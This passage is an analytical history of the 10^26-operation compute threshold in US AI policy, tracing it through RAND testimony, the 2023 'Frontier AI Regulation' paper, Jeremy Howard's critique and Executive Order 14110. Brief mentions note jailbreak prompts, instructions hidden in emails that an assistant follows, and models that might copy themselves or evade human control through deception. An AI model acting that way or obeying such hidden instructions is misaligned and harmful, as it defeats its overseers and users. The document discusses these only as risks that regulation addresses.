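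The threshold of 100 billion parameters was also low compared with the threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, but its training took only about one three-hundredth of 10^26 operations. Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with exactly 100 billion parameters would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, roughly 13 times the unofficial figure for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb at the time, its training would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about an eightieth of 10^26.

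If the leaked details about GPT-4 are right, its cluster and the finished model would both have been large enough to report, but its training run would not. A run of 10^26 operations could hardly have stayed below the other two thresholds in 2023, because it would have needed far more than 1,000 chips and would almost certainly have produced a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

This mismatch may be reasonable, because each threshold applies to a different thing, and companies can build or sell a cluster long before anyone trains a large model on it. Alstott argued that the government needed to see every stage of development, from hardware through training to release, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. On that view, a low threshold for clusters makes sense as an early warning. Alstott did not use a parameter count, which is a poor guide to the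 effort behind a model because it leaves out how much data the developer used. It is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, where the total can be several times the number of active parameters.

His threshold of 10,000 chips also fits better with 10^26 operations. That many H100s could finish such a run in about nine and a half months, and 10,000 A100s in about two and a half years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s. Alstott's threshold would therefore still cover some clusters too small to complete the run in a few months, but it is much closer to the number of chips needed than a threshold of 1,000.

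### The earliest public use of 10^26

Matheny's House testimony of 22 June 2023 may be the first public use of 10^26 operations as a threshold in a policy proposal. Several documents from the preceding months came close to proposing a threshold but gave no number.

The best known is the open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Readers wondered what "more powerful" meant, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* replied that total training computation was a good proxy for a model's power. It suggested that a pause could apply to runs "exceeding some threshold", but gave no figure. Shavit's paper of the same month also left the number open, using the placeholder "X FLOPs".

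*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's longer policy paper, came out on 12 April, a week before Matheny first gave figures. It recommended that developers complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of computing power, and that governments monitor how data centres use their machines. It also endorsed the economist Anton Korinek's plan for a national AI agency that would itself decide which systems to oversee, for example those above a certain level of compute. The paper's section on computing power did not propose a specific amount.

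That section did contain a chart with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 7,000% more compute than GPT-3, which works out at roughly 2.2 × 10^25 operations. So by mid-April, two months before Matheny's House testimony, a reader could have worked out that 10^26 was four or five times the estimate for the largest known model. This makes it plausible that Alstott's comparison in September reflected the original thinking behind the number, but it does not show that Matheny had made the same comparison in June.

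In May 2023 the White House asked the public for advice on national AI priorities. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that frontier developers report training runs "above a certain threshold" and that cloud companies check the identity of customers buying compute above "some very large size". The paper's summary of recommendations gave no figure for either threshold.

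An earlier use could still turn up, because AI companies sent their own submissions to governments during this period and laboratory staff were already interested in the subject. The Future of Life Institute cites a detailed proposal for government monitoring of compute that several Anthropic employees wrote in August 2022 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Matheny may not have come up with the number himself, even if no earlier document contains it. People in this field knew of each other's work long before publication, as with the paper by Sastry and colleagues. The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, which also gives 10^26 as an example, came out in early July, two weeks after the House hearing. It had many authors and must have existed in draft by the time of the hearing. Matheny could have taken the figure from that group, they could have taken it from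 RAND, or both could have heard it from someone else.

Several people may also have arrived at 10^26 separately. Anyone who knew the estimate for GPT-4 and wanted a round number above it would probably have chosen the next power of ten. Two documents that share this figure are therefore weaker evidence of a common source than two that share a less round one, such as 7 × 10^25.

Alstott wrote in a footnote that his testimony built on Matheny's, and he cited the June statement as an example. Press reports later said that RAND helped draft the executive order. That would help explain how the number got from a hearing into law, but not where Matheny found it.

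## The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation and its example of 10^26

In early July 2023, two weeks after Matheny gave the House science committee his figure of 10^26 operations, 24 researchers and lawyers published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They argued that governments should set safety standards for the most advanced AI models, require reports on them and perhaps license them. In an appendix on how a law might define such models, they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold.

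Markus Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A third of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research lab. Yonadav Shavit, who had proposed the system for inspecting chips, contributed while a contractor for OpenAI. The others came from universities, think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and CNAS, and the law firm Akin Gump. According to a notice on the first page, the authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the example of 10^26 is weak evidence of what any of these companies wanted.

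### Why they wanted rules before release

Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The dangerous abilities they gave as examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They did not think any existing model had such abilities to a dangerous enough degree, but thought the next generation might. They excluded specialised models, such as those that design toxic chemicals, because they thought more targeted laws would suit such models better.

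They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. The paper's term for this is the "unexpected capabilities problem." Besides the jump in arithmetic described earlier, language models had shown sudden improvements at unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users also discover new abilities after release, for example by telling a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine.

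Other researchers had argued that many of these jumps are an effect of scoring, because steady improvement can look sudden on a test that gives credit only for completely correct answers. Anderljung and colleagues replied that a completely correct answer is often what matters, as in mathematics, and that nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit measure would predict it. The dispute matters for compute thresholds because, if abilities rose smoothly, researchers could in principle estimate how much compute would make a model dangerous and set the threshold there. If abilities jump, more compute still makes danger more likely, but nobody can calculate the amount at which it begins.

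The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control what people do with a released model. Users find prompts that get around its safeguards, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Many abilities also have both useful and harmful applications, such as writing persuasive text, which can serve as advertising or propaganda.

The proliferation problem is that models spread quickly once someone publishes, imitates or steals them. About a week after Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers, users posted copies on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model. A rule that applied only to users such as hospitals or banks would therefore miss criminals and hostile governments, and might come too late.

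### Standards, reports and licences

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to meet at least four standards:

- assess each model for dangerous abilities and for how well they can control it;
- let outside experts examine it;
- follow a set procedure that ties the form of release, or a decision not to release, to the assessed risk;
- keep monitoring the model after release, with a short reassessment perhaps every three months.

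Regulators would also need information about what companies were building. They could start by encouraging voluntary disclosure, then make reports compulsory, audit companies and protect whistleblowers. The paper compares compulsory reports to the financial statements that American companies must file under securities law.

The mildest way to enforce the standards was voluntary certification, which Anderljung and colleagues thought would probably be insufficient. A regulator could instead have the power to fine companies that broke them. The strictest option was to require a licence before a company released a frontier model widely, and possibly before it trained one. A licence for release would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence for training could require the company to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each run. Approval this early is less common in other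 industries, but experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the US government.

The paper supports licensing by quoting Matheny's testimony at the Senate hearing in April, where he called for "a licensing regime" that would take account of the compute used to build models. He had prepared his figure of 10^27 bit operations for the same hearing, but the paper cites him only on licensing and takes no number from him.

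*Frontier AI Regulation* did not propose licensing the models of 2023, because the burden on developers seemed out of proportion to the risk. It argued that licences would make sense only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate.

The choice between these duties affects how the law can define the models it covers. A regulator who licenses releases can test the finished model, but one who licenses training must decide whether the rules cover a model before it exists.

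### Defining a model that does not exist yet

Appendix A of the paper discusses this difficulty. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a definition that covered only models with a real chance of being dangerous and that a developer could apply before training. It would therefore have to be based on the model's planned data, algorithms and compute rather than test results.

A law would have to specify which abilities are dangerous enough to regulate, distinguish foundation models from specialised ones, and identify the training runs that might produce a dangerous foundation model. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous abilities up to date, although it might gradually lengthen the list until it burdened ordinary developers. The law could distinguish foundation models from specialised ones by, for example, naming types of model or typical behaviour. The paper gives no "definite recommendation"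 on how to identify the training runs, but it describes some options.

The simplest option was a compute threshold. Any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, would count as potentially dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues saw several advantages:

- The rule is simple and objective.
- Developers plan the compute for a large run carefully, for both technical and financial reasons, so they know in advance whether the rule will apply.
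- More compute tends to give a model broader and stronger abilities, so it should also make dangerous ones more likely.
- Compute is expensive, so a developer who can afford to cross the threshold can probably afford to comply.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also describes two main problems with a compute threshold. Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold over time, and a developer could publish a model just below the threshold for someone else to train further. One remedy for the second problem would be to put minimal requirements on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, these requirements would begin at 10^25 or 10^24.

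The second problem is most serious for models just under the threshold. Someone who starts with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs only about 11% more compute to reach 10^26, whereas someone who starts at 10^25 needs to add nine times the original amount. Few people could afford that in 2023, and those who could might as well have trained their own model.

### Three uses of one number

The figure appears twice in Appendix A and once in a footnote to the main text, with a different purpose each time.

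| Place | Purpose of 10^26 FLOP | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote to the main text | To identify models that may advance the state of the art | Estimates suggest it is more than any model had used |
| Appendix A, on compute thresholds | To identify models that might be dangerous | Compute goes together with capability |
| End of Appendix A | To exempt every model below it | Small and academic developers need certainty that the rules do not cover them |

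Only the main-text footnote gives a reason that bears on the size of the number. In it, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could begin with models trained on a very large amount of compute, perhaps more than any model to date, and that 10^26 would meet this test. They cited a chart from the website Our World in Data, which used Sevilla and colleagues' dataset. 10^26 is above the estimate for GPT-4, but so are 3 × 10^25 and 10^27. Alstott made the same comparison in his Senate testimony two months later. An article on the legal site Lawfare, written after the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, again argued for regulating models trained with much more compute than any before them.

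Some of the paper's authors would have gone further and defined frontier AI from the start as development that pushes beyond existing capabilities. A regulator would then only have to compare a planned model with existing ones, not judge how dangerous it might be.

The two uses of 10^26 in Appendix A require different evidence. A regulator needs some reason to worry about very large models to treat those above 10^26 as potentially dangerous, but exempting everything below it takes some confidence that smaller models are safe. In mid-2023 that confidence could come only from experience with existing models, the largest of which had probably used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody had tested a model between that size and 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have been exempt, even though it would have used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 and been a good example of the next generation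 that worried Anderljung and colleagues. They did call the exemption "initial" and put "say" before the number, so they evidently expected someone to revise it.

In a footnote to the exemption, "Frontier AI Regulation" estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone". The figure was based on two published estimates of how much compute a dollar buys, one from Epoch AI and one from Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. The implied price is about a dollar for every 10^18 operations. At the price OpenAI paid for GPT-4, according to the leaked account, 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $290 million, so $100 million was near the low end.

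The cost of training indicates which developers would fall outside the rules, but not how dangerous a model is. At about $100 million, a university or small company was very unlikely to reach 10^26 operations by accident. A threshold of 10^25, at about $10 million, would also have been beyond most university laboratories, though it would have affected more companies. Anderljung and colleagues did not claim to have derived 10^26 from a cost of $100 million.

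### A threshold that falls over time

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall as algorithms improve, using a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests. If new models began to get the same scores with half the compute, the threshold would fall to match. They compared this to dollar amounts in American laws that rise automatically with consumer prices.

They did not write out a formula, but a simple one shows how quickly such a threshold might move. Suppose better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the estimate given earlier, and the threshold starts at 10^26 in July 2023:

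threshold after *t* months = 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/9)

The figure would fall from 10^26 in July 2023 to 5 × 10^25 by April 2024, and would reach 10^25, the level of the European threshold, after about two and a half years. By July 2026 it would be 6.25 × 10^24, a sixteenth of its original level.

A falling threshold would keep up with what models can do, but developers could no longer be sure years ahead whether the rules would cover them. The threshold would also cost less to reach. At the chip prices used earlier, a sixteenth of 10^26 operations costs $6.5 million to $13 million, even before computing gets cheaper. The rules would then cover many of the smaller developers whom the exemption was meant to protect. That may be the right result if danger depends on what a model can do, but compute would no longer be a good sign that a developer can pay for compliance.

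Another difficulty is that a test of AI models stops being useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, whereas a consumer price index can run for decades. The regulator would have to keep replacing tests and find a way to link the old scores to the new ones.

The appendix also describes an alternative that starts from models already shown to be safe. If a very capable model is found to have no dangerous abilities, any model expected to perform worse is presumably safe too, and the rules would need to cover only models expected to perform better. The limit would then rise as regulators learned more, and the rules would cover fewer models.

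Anderljung and colleagues also saw serious problems with this method. Suppose model A used more compute and data than model B, and tests have shown A to be safe. B might still be more dangerous if its developer used a better algorithm or better data. To compare them, the regulator would need details that companies guard closely and that are hard to interpret. The method also depends on showing that A is safe, and elsewhere in the paper they say it is nearly impossible to test a foundation model for everything it might do. A compute threshold avoids these problems because it depends only on compute, which is also its main weakness.

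### Whether the number came before the executive order

The paper was revised in November 2023, just after President Biden signed the executive order, but it had used the figure of 10^26 before then, so the figure was not copied from the order. Anderljung discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, when the paper had "just been published". He said that the proposed rules were aimed at models using more compute than most existing ones, and that "the number that we point to" was at least 10^26. He also mentioned data and new algorithms as signs that a model might be at the frontier, so he did not regard compute as the only test.

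The $100 million footnote is harder to date, because Anderljung did not mention the cost in that part of the interview, but it was probably in the July version too. The November text shows little sign of rewriting. Its latest reference is dated June 2023, and its conclusion still describes the United States as a country that "could be" a leader in adopting such rules.

### Objections to licensing

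The authors thanked Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, among others, for feedback. Within days of the paper's publication, Howard attacked its proposal in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended his essay the same month in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023).

Howard worried mainly about power becoming concentrated in a few companies. He argued that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, and nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. The only way to guarantee safety would be to keep the full model inside a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. If AI became very powerful, those companies could become more powerful than governments. Licences would make this worse, because newcomers would need permission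 to compete, and established companies would try to influence the board that granted it. Howard also pointed out that many of the people who wrote the paper had connections to OpenAI and Google.

Anderljung and colleagues list concentration of power, abuse by governments and industry influence over regulators among the risks of their own proposal, though they do not answer Howard by name. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to act against companies that abuse their dominance, and advice from academics and civil society before any rules take effect. These aims are sensible, but the paper gives little detail on how to achieve them. Howard's point about industry influence has some force because a third of the authors had ties to companies that might have received the first licences.

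Howard also thought the rules would fail because people could steal models or spend "$100m or so" to train their own, which many large companies and most governments could afford. Anderljung and colleagues found that sum reassuring about small developers, but Howard took it to mean that far too many organisations could build a frontier model. He added that volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, so enforcement would eventually mean monitoring everyone's machines.

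The two sides largely agree about theft, which "Frontier AI Regulation" used as an argument for security rules during training. The paper also conceded that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate uses and prepare defences. The two sides disagree about whether so many people will be able to build them. Connections between home computers are much slower than those between chips in a data centre, which makes very large shared training runs difficult, and Howard accepted that such a project would be hard to organise.

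He proposed regulating how people use AI instead. He considered it a mistake to treat training as a harmful activity, because a model is a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and would protect likely targets directly, for example by securing machines that print DNA.

Anderljung and colleagues also supported screening synthetic DNA orders, but only in addition to rules for developers. They pointed out that companies use models internally and test them with outside workers well before release, so training is not clearly separate from use. Howard's argument is strongest for dangers that people can identify and guard against in advance, and weaker if a model has unexpected abilities or the person using it is beyond the reach of the law.

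In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned in a 2023 footnote that a government could license a company rather than an activity. Under this approach, lawmakers don't have to predict whether a particular model will be dangerous, but they still have to decide which developers are large enough to regulate.

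## The US executive order of October 2023 and its 10^26 trigger

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and much of this one told agencies to write guidelines, study risks or hire specialists. Section 4.2 went further. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make private companies report on their most powerful AI models, starting with any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). There is also a copy in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. (Plain-text copies tend to lose the superscript, so the threshold appears as "1026".)

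### What companies had to report

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The Secretary had 90 days to impose it, until 28 January 2024. Companies would then have to keep the government informed about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
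- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- how the finished model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for red-team tests, so reporting would start about six months before the guidance was due. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit weaknesses in software, or could copy itself.

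Under Section 4.2, a company whose model did badly in a test had to report the result but could still release the model, because the section did not let the government block it. This requirement was much weaker than the licences that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a few months earlier.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority, as Matheny had recommended in April. The stated aim was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. The White House needed an existing law because it could not give itself new powers over companies. On a press call about the order, a senior official admitted that the administration had no authority to make AI companies watermark their output, according to *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk.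 The government could only help develop watermarking technology and standards.

The rule for cloud companies was based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a national emergency. Biden sent Congress a letter the same day, printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023), to give notice that he was using the act. American cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Egan and Heim had proposed a broader scheme that would have checked every large customer, American or foreign.

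The cloud rule also used 10^26 operations, but unlike the rule for developers, it applied only to models trained on a very fast cluster in a single data centre. A foreign customer who split a training run between several data centres could therefore have argued that the cloud rule did not apply, even if the total was well above 10^26.

### How the order counts operations

The rule for developers covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". Because it included integer operations, a developer could not avoid it by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. As in Matheny's June proposal, each operation counted the same regardless of how many bits the numbers had.

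The order defines a floating-point operation more broadly than researchers usually do, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In programming, an assignment stores a value in a variable. Published estimates of training compute leave out assignments and count mainly multiplications and additions, so a developer who took the definition literally could arrive at a much higher total. The drafters probably did not intend this, because published estimates for GPT-4 and other models would then have been a poor guide to which models the rule covered.

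The order also has no rule on whether to count post-training, failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic data. These gaps mattered little in 2023, when fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's total and the largest known model was far below the threshold. They would matter more once developers began spending a large share of their compute on reasoning training.

The order also causes confusion by using "computing power" in two senses. In the rule for models it means the total number of operations used in training, but in the rule for clusters it means the speed of the machines. The trade news site CIO Dive confused the two and gave the threshold for models as 10^26 floating-point operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about a million clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

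The wording on timing is also slightly awkward, because the threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while the reporting duty also covered training that a company was only planning. The two are consistent if the company applies the threshold to the total number of operations it plans to use.

### A temporary threshold

The order set the 10^26 threshold to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the "technical conditions" that would decide which models were subject to reporting. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before defining these conditions, and then update them regularly.

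The Secretary could have set new conditions that used a higher or lower amount of compute, added a test of abilities, or dropped compute altogether. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as algorithms improved, but the order left the matter to officials' judgement.

The order also set no deadline for defining the conditions in the developers' rule, although it gave the Secretary 90 days to define the equivalent conditions in the cloud rule. The temporary threshold for developers could therefore have stayed in force for years.

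Replacing the compute threshold would have been hard in any case. Henshall (2023) reported in the TIME article *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that, in the view of Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify. A compute threshold let the government start collecting reports before anyone had solved this problem. It also meant that the drafters needed only a reasonable starting point, not proof that danger begins at 10^26 operations, which may be why the order does not explain the figure.

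### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has no compute figure. To qualify, a model must:

- be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data, without labels written by people);
- have "at least tens of billions of parameters";
- be useful in a wide range of contexts;
- perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

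The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities. Anderljung and colleagues had named nearly the same dangers in July, along with persuasive disinformation, which is not among the order's examples. In an annotated copy of the text (CNAS, 2023), Scharre called the order's three risks "somewhat speculative" but added that the best models had shown early signs of such abilities.

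The size requirement is vague but easy to meet, and GPT-3 was well above it in 2020. A model with only 20 billion parameters would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 60 times the unofficial figure for GPT-4's training data. Almost any language model above the compute threshold would therefore have been large enough to meet the definition.

A model could easily meet only one of the two tests, the definition or the threshold. If researchers had found in November 2023 that GPT-4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, it might well have met the definition. But OpenAI would not have had to report on it under the temporary rule, because the model's estimated training compute was below 10^26. The threshold also applied to "any model", so a company that trained a harmless one with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably have had to report. The word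 "potential" in the description of the duty helps to explain this mismatch. A company cannot test a model's abilities before training it, so the order used a large amount of compute as a sign that the model might turn out to be dangerous.

The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. So the drafters thought that some models below 10^26 operations might be unsafe.

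### The reason an official gave

A senior administration official explained the threshold's purpose most clearly on a White House press call, held on Sunday 29 October according to McCue (2023), in *Biden Issues ‘Landmark’ Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk and CIO Dive both reported the call when the order came out the next day, quoting the official without giving a name. The official said that, to their understanding, the rule "will not catch" anything then on the market, and described it as mainly a "forward-looking action for the next generation of models". The official added that it would catch the most powerful systems in the world but not those trained by graduate students or "even professors".

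MeriTalk quotes the official as referring to "a threshold of capability". CIO Dive connects the remark to 10^26, and compute is the only measure in the temporary rule that would have excluded every existing model. The official seems to have used "capability" loosely to mean training compute, which people often treated as a forecast of a model's abilities. CIO Dive also reported that the threshold applied to all the order's safety provisions, but NIST's work on red-team testing did not depend on it.

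The official gave this explanation to reporters as the government announced the rule, which makes it good evidence of what the White House wanted the threshold to do. It is also consistent with another remark that CIO Dive attributes to a senior administration official, that the White House had not considered restricting models that were already public, such as by removing them from the market.

However, the remark does not explain why the drafters chose 10^26, because many other large numbers would also have excluded existing models. The official also began with "my understanding is", which suggests they were passing on a colleague's technical advice. The point about professors explains the choice even less, because few professors could have paid for a run of even 10^25 operations. The order's wording exempted most of them anyway, because the duty to report on models applied to "companies",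 whereas the duty to report on computing clusters also applied to individuals and other organisations.

### Why the next power of ten fits

GPT-4 gives a better idea of why 10^26 might have seemed right. In TIME, Henshall called it the most capable publicly available model and compared the threshold with Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. That estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 4.8 times as high. If the compute used for the largest models grew fourfold a year, a developer would reach 10^26 about 13 or 14 months after GPT-4.

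The same calculation shows how other thresholds would have worked. The last column counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Threshold | Multiple of GPT-4's estimate | Date reached at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.5 | Already passed |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.4 | June 2023 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2.4 | October 2023 |
| 10^26 | 4.8 | April 2024 |
| 10^27 | 48 | December 2025 |

A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and the official said the White House did not want to cover that model. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 might have covered it too, since the plausible range for GPT-4's training compute extends to 3.4 × 10^25. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have been above that range, but on this trend a new model could have reached it in the month Biden signed the order. With a threshold of 10^27, the government might have waited more than two years for its first report on a model.

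If the drafters wanted a power of ten that would exclude current models and include the next ones, 10^26 was the only choice. This does not show that anyone made the calculation, but it means the figure needs no elaborate explanation, such as a study of when models become dangerous.

The timing would also have suited the reporting duty. GPT-4's training reportedly took 90 to 100 days, and developers usually test a model for some time before releasing it. A model due for release in April 2024 would probably have been in training around January, when the duty was supposed to take effect. The government could have learned about it before training finished.

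The date depends heavily on the growth rate. At fivefold growth a year, a model would have reached 10^26 by March 2024. At the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for the largest models, a doubling every ten months, it would have taken until about January 2025. All these dates assume that the estimate for GPT-4 is roughly right.

A "generation" of models has no fixed size either. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Another increase of that size would have required about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, far above the threshold. But a company could also have called a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations its next generation, and would not have had to report on it. A model could have used almost five times GPT-4's compute without reaching the threshold, and it could have been considerably more capable.

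Better algorithms would have made this gap more important over time. Suppose they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the estimate used earlier. By April 2024, a developer could have used 3.5 × 10^25 operations to get the performance that would have taken 10^26 with GPT-4's methods. The new model would have been well below the threshold but as capable as one the drafters might have expected the rule to cover. This is a good reason for the order's instruction to keep updating the conditions.

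### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Leaving existing models alone was already part of White House policy before the order. On 21 July 2023, Biden met leaders of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, OpenAI and other companies (Texas Public Radio, 2023). The companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than those already released. By October, McCue reports, 15 American companies had signed up.

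The commitments therefore applied to nearly the same models as the order, those just above the best existing ones, but defined them by comparison instead of by a compute figure. This is probably the best evidence that the White House started with the idea of covering new, more powerful models and then looked for a number to express it. The press-call remark is consistent with this.

Comparing a new model's power with that of existing models is good enough for a promise but awkward in a legal duty. Companies could disagree about which model is more powerful, especially if the new one is better at programming and worse at something else. They also cannot compare them until the new model is trained. A compute figure avoids both problems.

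As algorithms improved, a developer could also have made a model more powerful than GPT-4 with less compute. The commitments would have covered that model, but the order's temporary threshold would not have.

### RAND's part in the drafting

By the time Biden signed the order, Matheny and Alstott, both of RAND, and Anderljung and colleagues had each already published 10^26 as a possible threshold. The RAND figures matter most because there is evidence that RAND staff helped write the order.

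In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. The following September, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny in which Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, repeated this account. Cruz also wrote that a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with drafting it.

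RAND described its role more modestly. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another part of the reply, where the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. RAND later said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order, which could be true even if his colleagues wrote parts of it.

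Some accounts of RAND's role go further than the evidence. DailyAI, summarising Politico's report, describes RAND as having drafted "the final documents". Cruz wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the drafting, especially of Section 4. He had strong reasons to play up RAND's influence, and his evidence was Politico's report, Matheny's acknowledgement and the order's resemblance to Alstott's testimony. Texas Public Radio reported that, according to a senior White House official, agencies' own AI leaders had also been involved in developing the order.

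The order supports the view that RAND influenced the reporting duty. Like Matheny's proposals, it used the Defense Production Act and required reports on large models, training and computing clusters. The White House is unlikely to have arrived at this combination without knowing his testimony. The shared figure of 10^26 is weaker evidence, because anyone looking for a round number above GPT-4's training compute could have chosen it.

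The order also departed from some of RAND's other figures. Matheny had suggested reports on models with more than 100 billion parameters, but the order's definition required only "tens of billions". He and Alstott had measured clusters by the number of chips, whereas the order measured them by speed. So someone reconsidered the numbers between the testimony and the final text. They may also have reviewed 10^26 and decided to keep it, or they may have left it alone because it was temporary and no better figure was available.

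Cruz argued that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. It covered many of the same subjects but usually imposed weaker duties. Alstott wanted developers to protect their largest models from theft, while the order made them report their existing protections. He wanted an independent assessment that could stop an unsafe model, but the order required only that developers report test results. He wanted the operators of large clusters to identify customers running very large computations, but the cloud rule applied only to foreign customers. The closest match is the screening of synthetic DNA purchases, which was to become a condition of federal funding for life-sciences research.

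### Whether the threshold favoured large companies

Critics of RAND's role objected mainly to its connections. Matheny was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic. According to Cruz, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with an interest in the risks of AI, had given RAND about $16 million for work on AI and other emerging technology. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, though Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to the commentary site Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation".

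These connections are a fair reason to ask whose interests the order served. Cruz thought it protected powerful, established AI companies. He also wrote that Section 4 allowed officials to monitor every company developing an AI model or even considering one. His letter does not mention the 10^26 threshold, which excluded nearly all of those companies.

The threshold itself only weakly supports his argument. A rule that protects large companies from competition usually puts costs on smaller rivals, but only a handful of companies could afford 10^26 operations in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies most likely to have to report first. A lower threshold, such as 10^24, would have burdened many more small developers.

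The large companies benefited from the choice because they did not have to report on the models they were already selling. They might also have gained if the Secretary had later lowered the threshold, because they would already have had staff to handle the reports. But the White House's stated aim of looking ahead to the next generation of models explains the exemption for existing models as well as the companies' interests do.

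### Officials and their ties to RAND

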